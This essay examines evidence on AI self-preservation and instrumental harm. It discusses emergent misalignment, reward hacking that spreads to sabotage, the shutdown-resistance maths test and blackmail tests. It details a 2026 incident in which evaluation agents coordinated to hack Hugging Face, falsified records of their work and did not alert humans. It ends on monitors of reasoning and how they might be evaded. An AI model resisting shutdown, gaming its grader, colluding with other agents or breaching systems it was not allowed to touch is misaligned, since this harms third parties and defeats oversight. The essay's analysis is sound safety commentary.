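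Melanie Mitchell thinks we see a survival instinct in these models because they use language so well. She told the magazine that nobody worries about the video generator Sora resisting shutdown so it can finish a video. She is right that language makes people quick to imagine a mind, but Sora can only make videos. An agent that can run commands on a computer can act on what it writes. Mitchell wants researchers to replace "improv games" with rigorous methods, ideally on models whose training data are public.

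### When training changes the character

Training can also lead a model to take on a role without a dramatic prompt. This happened to the model that turned malicious after learning to write insecure code, an effect that Betley and colleagues named "emergent misalignment" in 2025. Marks and colleagues think the training made the Assistant more of a villain.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a different mechanism: the narrow training erodes the model's earlier training in good behaviour. The study compared the outputs and internal workings of three versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, one trained as an assistant, and one trained to write insecure code.

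The two explanations make different predictions. If the training erodes good behaviour, the model should drift back towards its state before it became an assistant, when it had no settled character, whereas if the training gives it a malicious character, it should become more malicious than it was then. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, which counts against the erosion theory if the code itself causes the erosion. But writing insecure code for someone who wants it doesn't conflict with being a helpful assistant, so it may not erode good behaviour much.

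Either way, nobody had given the model a goal that harming people would advance, and its malice didn't protect it from anything. These experiments are the clearest evidence that a model can express hostility without an evolutionary history of its own, though expressing hostility in answer to a question is very different from carrying out an attack.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a related effect that began with reward hacking. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. This finding matters more for ordinary AI development than the insecure code experiment does, because developers don't normally train models to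 sabotage their customers, but models often find ways to cheat on their own.

### A maths quiz with an off switch

Palisade Research tested shutdown more directly in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered more questions.

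Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had orders to complete a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Clearer instructions affected the models differently. When the user told them to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers explained that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when they said that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

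Google DeepMind's researchers looked for the cause by reading the reasoning that their own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote in the same test. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they conclude that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when they made it explicit that accepting the shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them that they could shut themselves down by continuing to run the command.

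Some critics dispute the word "confusion". One compared the test to a maths quiz in which you are told to let anyone take your pen if they try, and argued that you couldn't hide the pen and then blame ambiguous instructions. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that the model infers that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but that this isn't a strong enough reason for it to disobey an explicit order.

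The DeepMind experiment can't show whether the agent was confused or was weighing the shutdown against its task, because a clear order would end the resistance in either case. To find out, researchers could keep the order clear and make the task matter more. An agent that had only been confused would still accept the shutdown, while one that was weighing it against its task might resist again, as the warehouse robot did when the penalty for disabling its switch was no longer large enough. Researchers could also give a model its goal through training instead of in the prompt, so that it wouldn't have to choose between two instructions.

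Grok 4's results are the hardest to attribute to confusion. It resisted shutdown two times out of three even after being told that the shutdown took priority over its current work, so it either misunderstood a fairly plain sentence or gave it too little weight. Thorstad replies that Grok 4 is one of thirteen models and has a reputation for being unusually risky, and that the results come from a single study of a single task. He regards most of the results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance.

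That is fair once the instructions are clear, but without clear instructions o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did. Whatever the model's motive, an off switch isn't very reliable if it works only when the user words the request carefully. As Thorstad concludes, people should make shutdown requests clear and explain the reasons for them, especially where a mistake could be catastrophic.

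### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that was not designed to see whether they would misbehave. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

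The fullest account of why the agents did it is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote for themselves as they worked. OpenAI did not pay the investigators but let them use its models for free in the analysis.

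By mistake, many of the agents were given tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit couldn't produce the flag. They soon worked out the flag another way. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would check their method and fail them for cheating. So they hoped to learn how the scorer worked from data stored at Hugging Face.

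METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of OpenAI's agents gave when they joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
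| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The exact figures are uncertain because METR did not check these classifications carefully and its analysts relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. But a wish to harm Hugging Face doesn't appear on the list. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, also said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

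The scorer OpenAI used did not run the check the agents were worried about. They could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed, so the attack gained them nothing. They were trying to get a passing grade under the grading they imagined, rather than doing their assigned task, which was to exploit a particular weakness honestly. A coding assistant is misaligned in the same way if it aims to pass the tests instead of writing software that works.

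OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this partly to training. The company later found that during one of the training runs behind the prototype, complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the grading code, became more common as the run went on, and that training then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

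The Hugging Face attack is the best real example so far of an AI doing harm as a means to an end. It is also a small-scale counterexample to the claim that only evolved drives would lead an AI to harm people of its own accord. Nobody ordered the attack, and the agents didn't need to hate Hugging Face or want to rule it. A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* wrote that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that.

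Some behaviour doesn't fit so neatly. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful. OpenAI describes agents that had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering access and login details for what they called the "swarm" or "collective". Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will want these kinds of resources, but an agent may also have gathered them because it had joined a group that was doing so. The agents divided up the work, apologised for mistakes and pressed one another to keep promises, all of which they could have learned from human writing.

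Unclear instructions explain much less here than in the maths quiz. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often said they were doing something unintended. It found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents were more confused about who had authority. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead as though it had permission after another agent wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

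A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and took no part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative, although it was probably also involved in the hacking. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in, and ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. In all the transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that tried.

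The agents' deceit was mostly aimed at the scorer. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of what they had done, and about 7% managed it in small trials. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. This fits the view that they were pursuing the grade, but it is less reassuring about what they would have done if a person had been an obstacle to getting it.

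OpenAI also tested how likely a model was to break into computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the chance could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. Krier's point that such behaviour depends on context therefore applies to real incidents as well as staged ones. But this attack happened during an ordinary evaluation at a leading company, without the emotional story of a staged test.

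OpenAI now plans to reward models for noticing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This will also test the explanation that the agents cared mainly about their grade. If they did, they should give up much more readily once giving up can earn a good grade.

### Agents that accepted the end of their own runs

There is little evidence that any current model values survival for its own sake, and the Hugging Face incident offers some evidence against it. The agents often needed a volunteer for an experiment that might crash the volunteer's own run or leave it unable to complete its task, and METR found many willing to take the risk. One agent with plenty of working time left agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer. It reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was "rational."

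Another, more reluctant agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining time, but apparently decided to keep its promise because the result would be valuable to so many others. A third dismantled its own experiment shortly before submitting its work because the risk of failing its task outweighed what the group might learn.

These agents protected their running time while it might still help them pass, and gave it up more easily once they believed they had already disqualified themselves. We would expect this behavior from an agent that valued survival only as a means to an end. A hare's fear of foxes, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether it has anything left to do.

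The comparison has a weakness, because ending one run doesn't delete the model, which continues in thousands of others. It would be consistent for an agent that cared about the model as a whole, or about its fellow agents, to sacrifice its own run for them. We can't tell from the transcripts what the agents would have done if the model itself had been at risk.

According to Thorstad, the models in the DeepMind experiments also stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained that they were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If the models had valued their own survival, this should have made them resist more. The explanation may have worked because it made the request sound more legitimate, but that would still mean that legitimacy mattered more to them than avoiding being wiped.

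The best evidence on the other side comes from the blackmail tests of 2025. In one version, Anthropic told the models that their replacement would have the same goals as they did, and many of them still sometimes resorted to blackmail. They couldn't have been protecting the goal, since the replacement would have pursued it just as well. Either they valued survival for its own sake or they were playing a part in a story. Playing a part seems more likely, because the emails in the test were so theatrical.

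A better test would drop the dramatic scenario. Researchers would tell a model plainly that it was about to be deleted and that it should not interfere. They would leave it no unfinished task and give it a way to escape that required it to give something up. The model would also have to believe that the situation was real. If it still escaped, and kept doing so when the researchers changed the details, survival for its own sake would be by far the best explanation. None of the models in these experiments and incidents has done this.

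### From these models to a superintelligence

Thorstad describes how people argue from such results to a larger danger: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so without substantial intervention some future systems probably will too, and so they will probably resist when what they are doing would lead to an existential catastrophe. He expects few people to dispute the first two claims, but thinks there is far too little evidence for the third. Nothing in the maths quiz would have caused significant harm, and a model that keeps solving maths problems against orders might well stop if people's lives depended on it.

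Good behaviour in small tests is also weak evidence about catastrophic situations, because a model that obeys when little is at stake may not obey when it could gain a great deal. The Hugging Face agents caused real harm, but METR did not investigate whether they would have been willing to do something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine this and to trace misbehaviour to the particular training that encouraged it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

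The figures also go out of date quickly. In blackmail tests, the rate for Claude models fell from as much as 96% to zero within about a year, after a change in training. So we can't use the rates for 2025 models to predict how their successors will behave, let alone a superintelligence that people might build by some other method. We can't rely on the improvement continuing either, since the attack on Hugging Face came later, from another company's models, and the blackmail tests would not have predicted the form it took.

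Nearly all this evidence about motives comes from what the models wrote while they worked. The Hugging Face agents described their cheating in plain English and seemed to assume that no scorer would read their reasoning. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A more capable system might do more of its thinking without writing it down, or realise that people were reading what it wrote. Researchers would then have to infer its motives from its actions alone, and a superintelligence waiting for a better opportunity to act against people could behave exactly like one that had no wish to.
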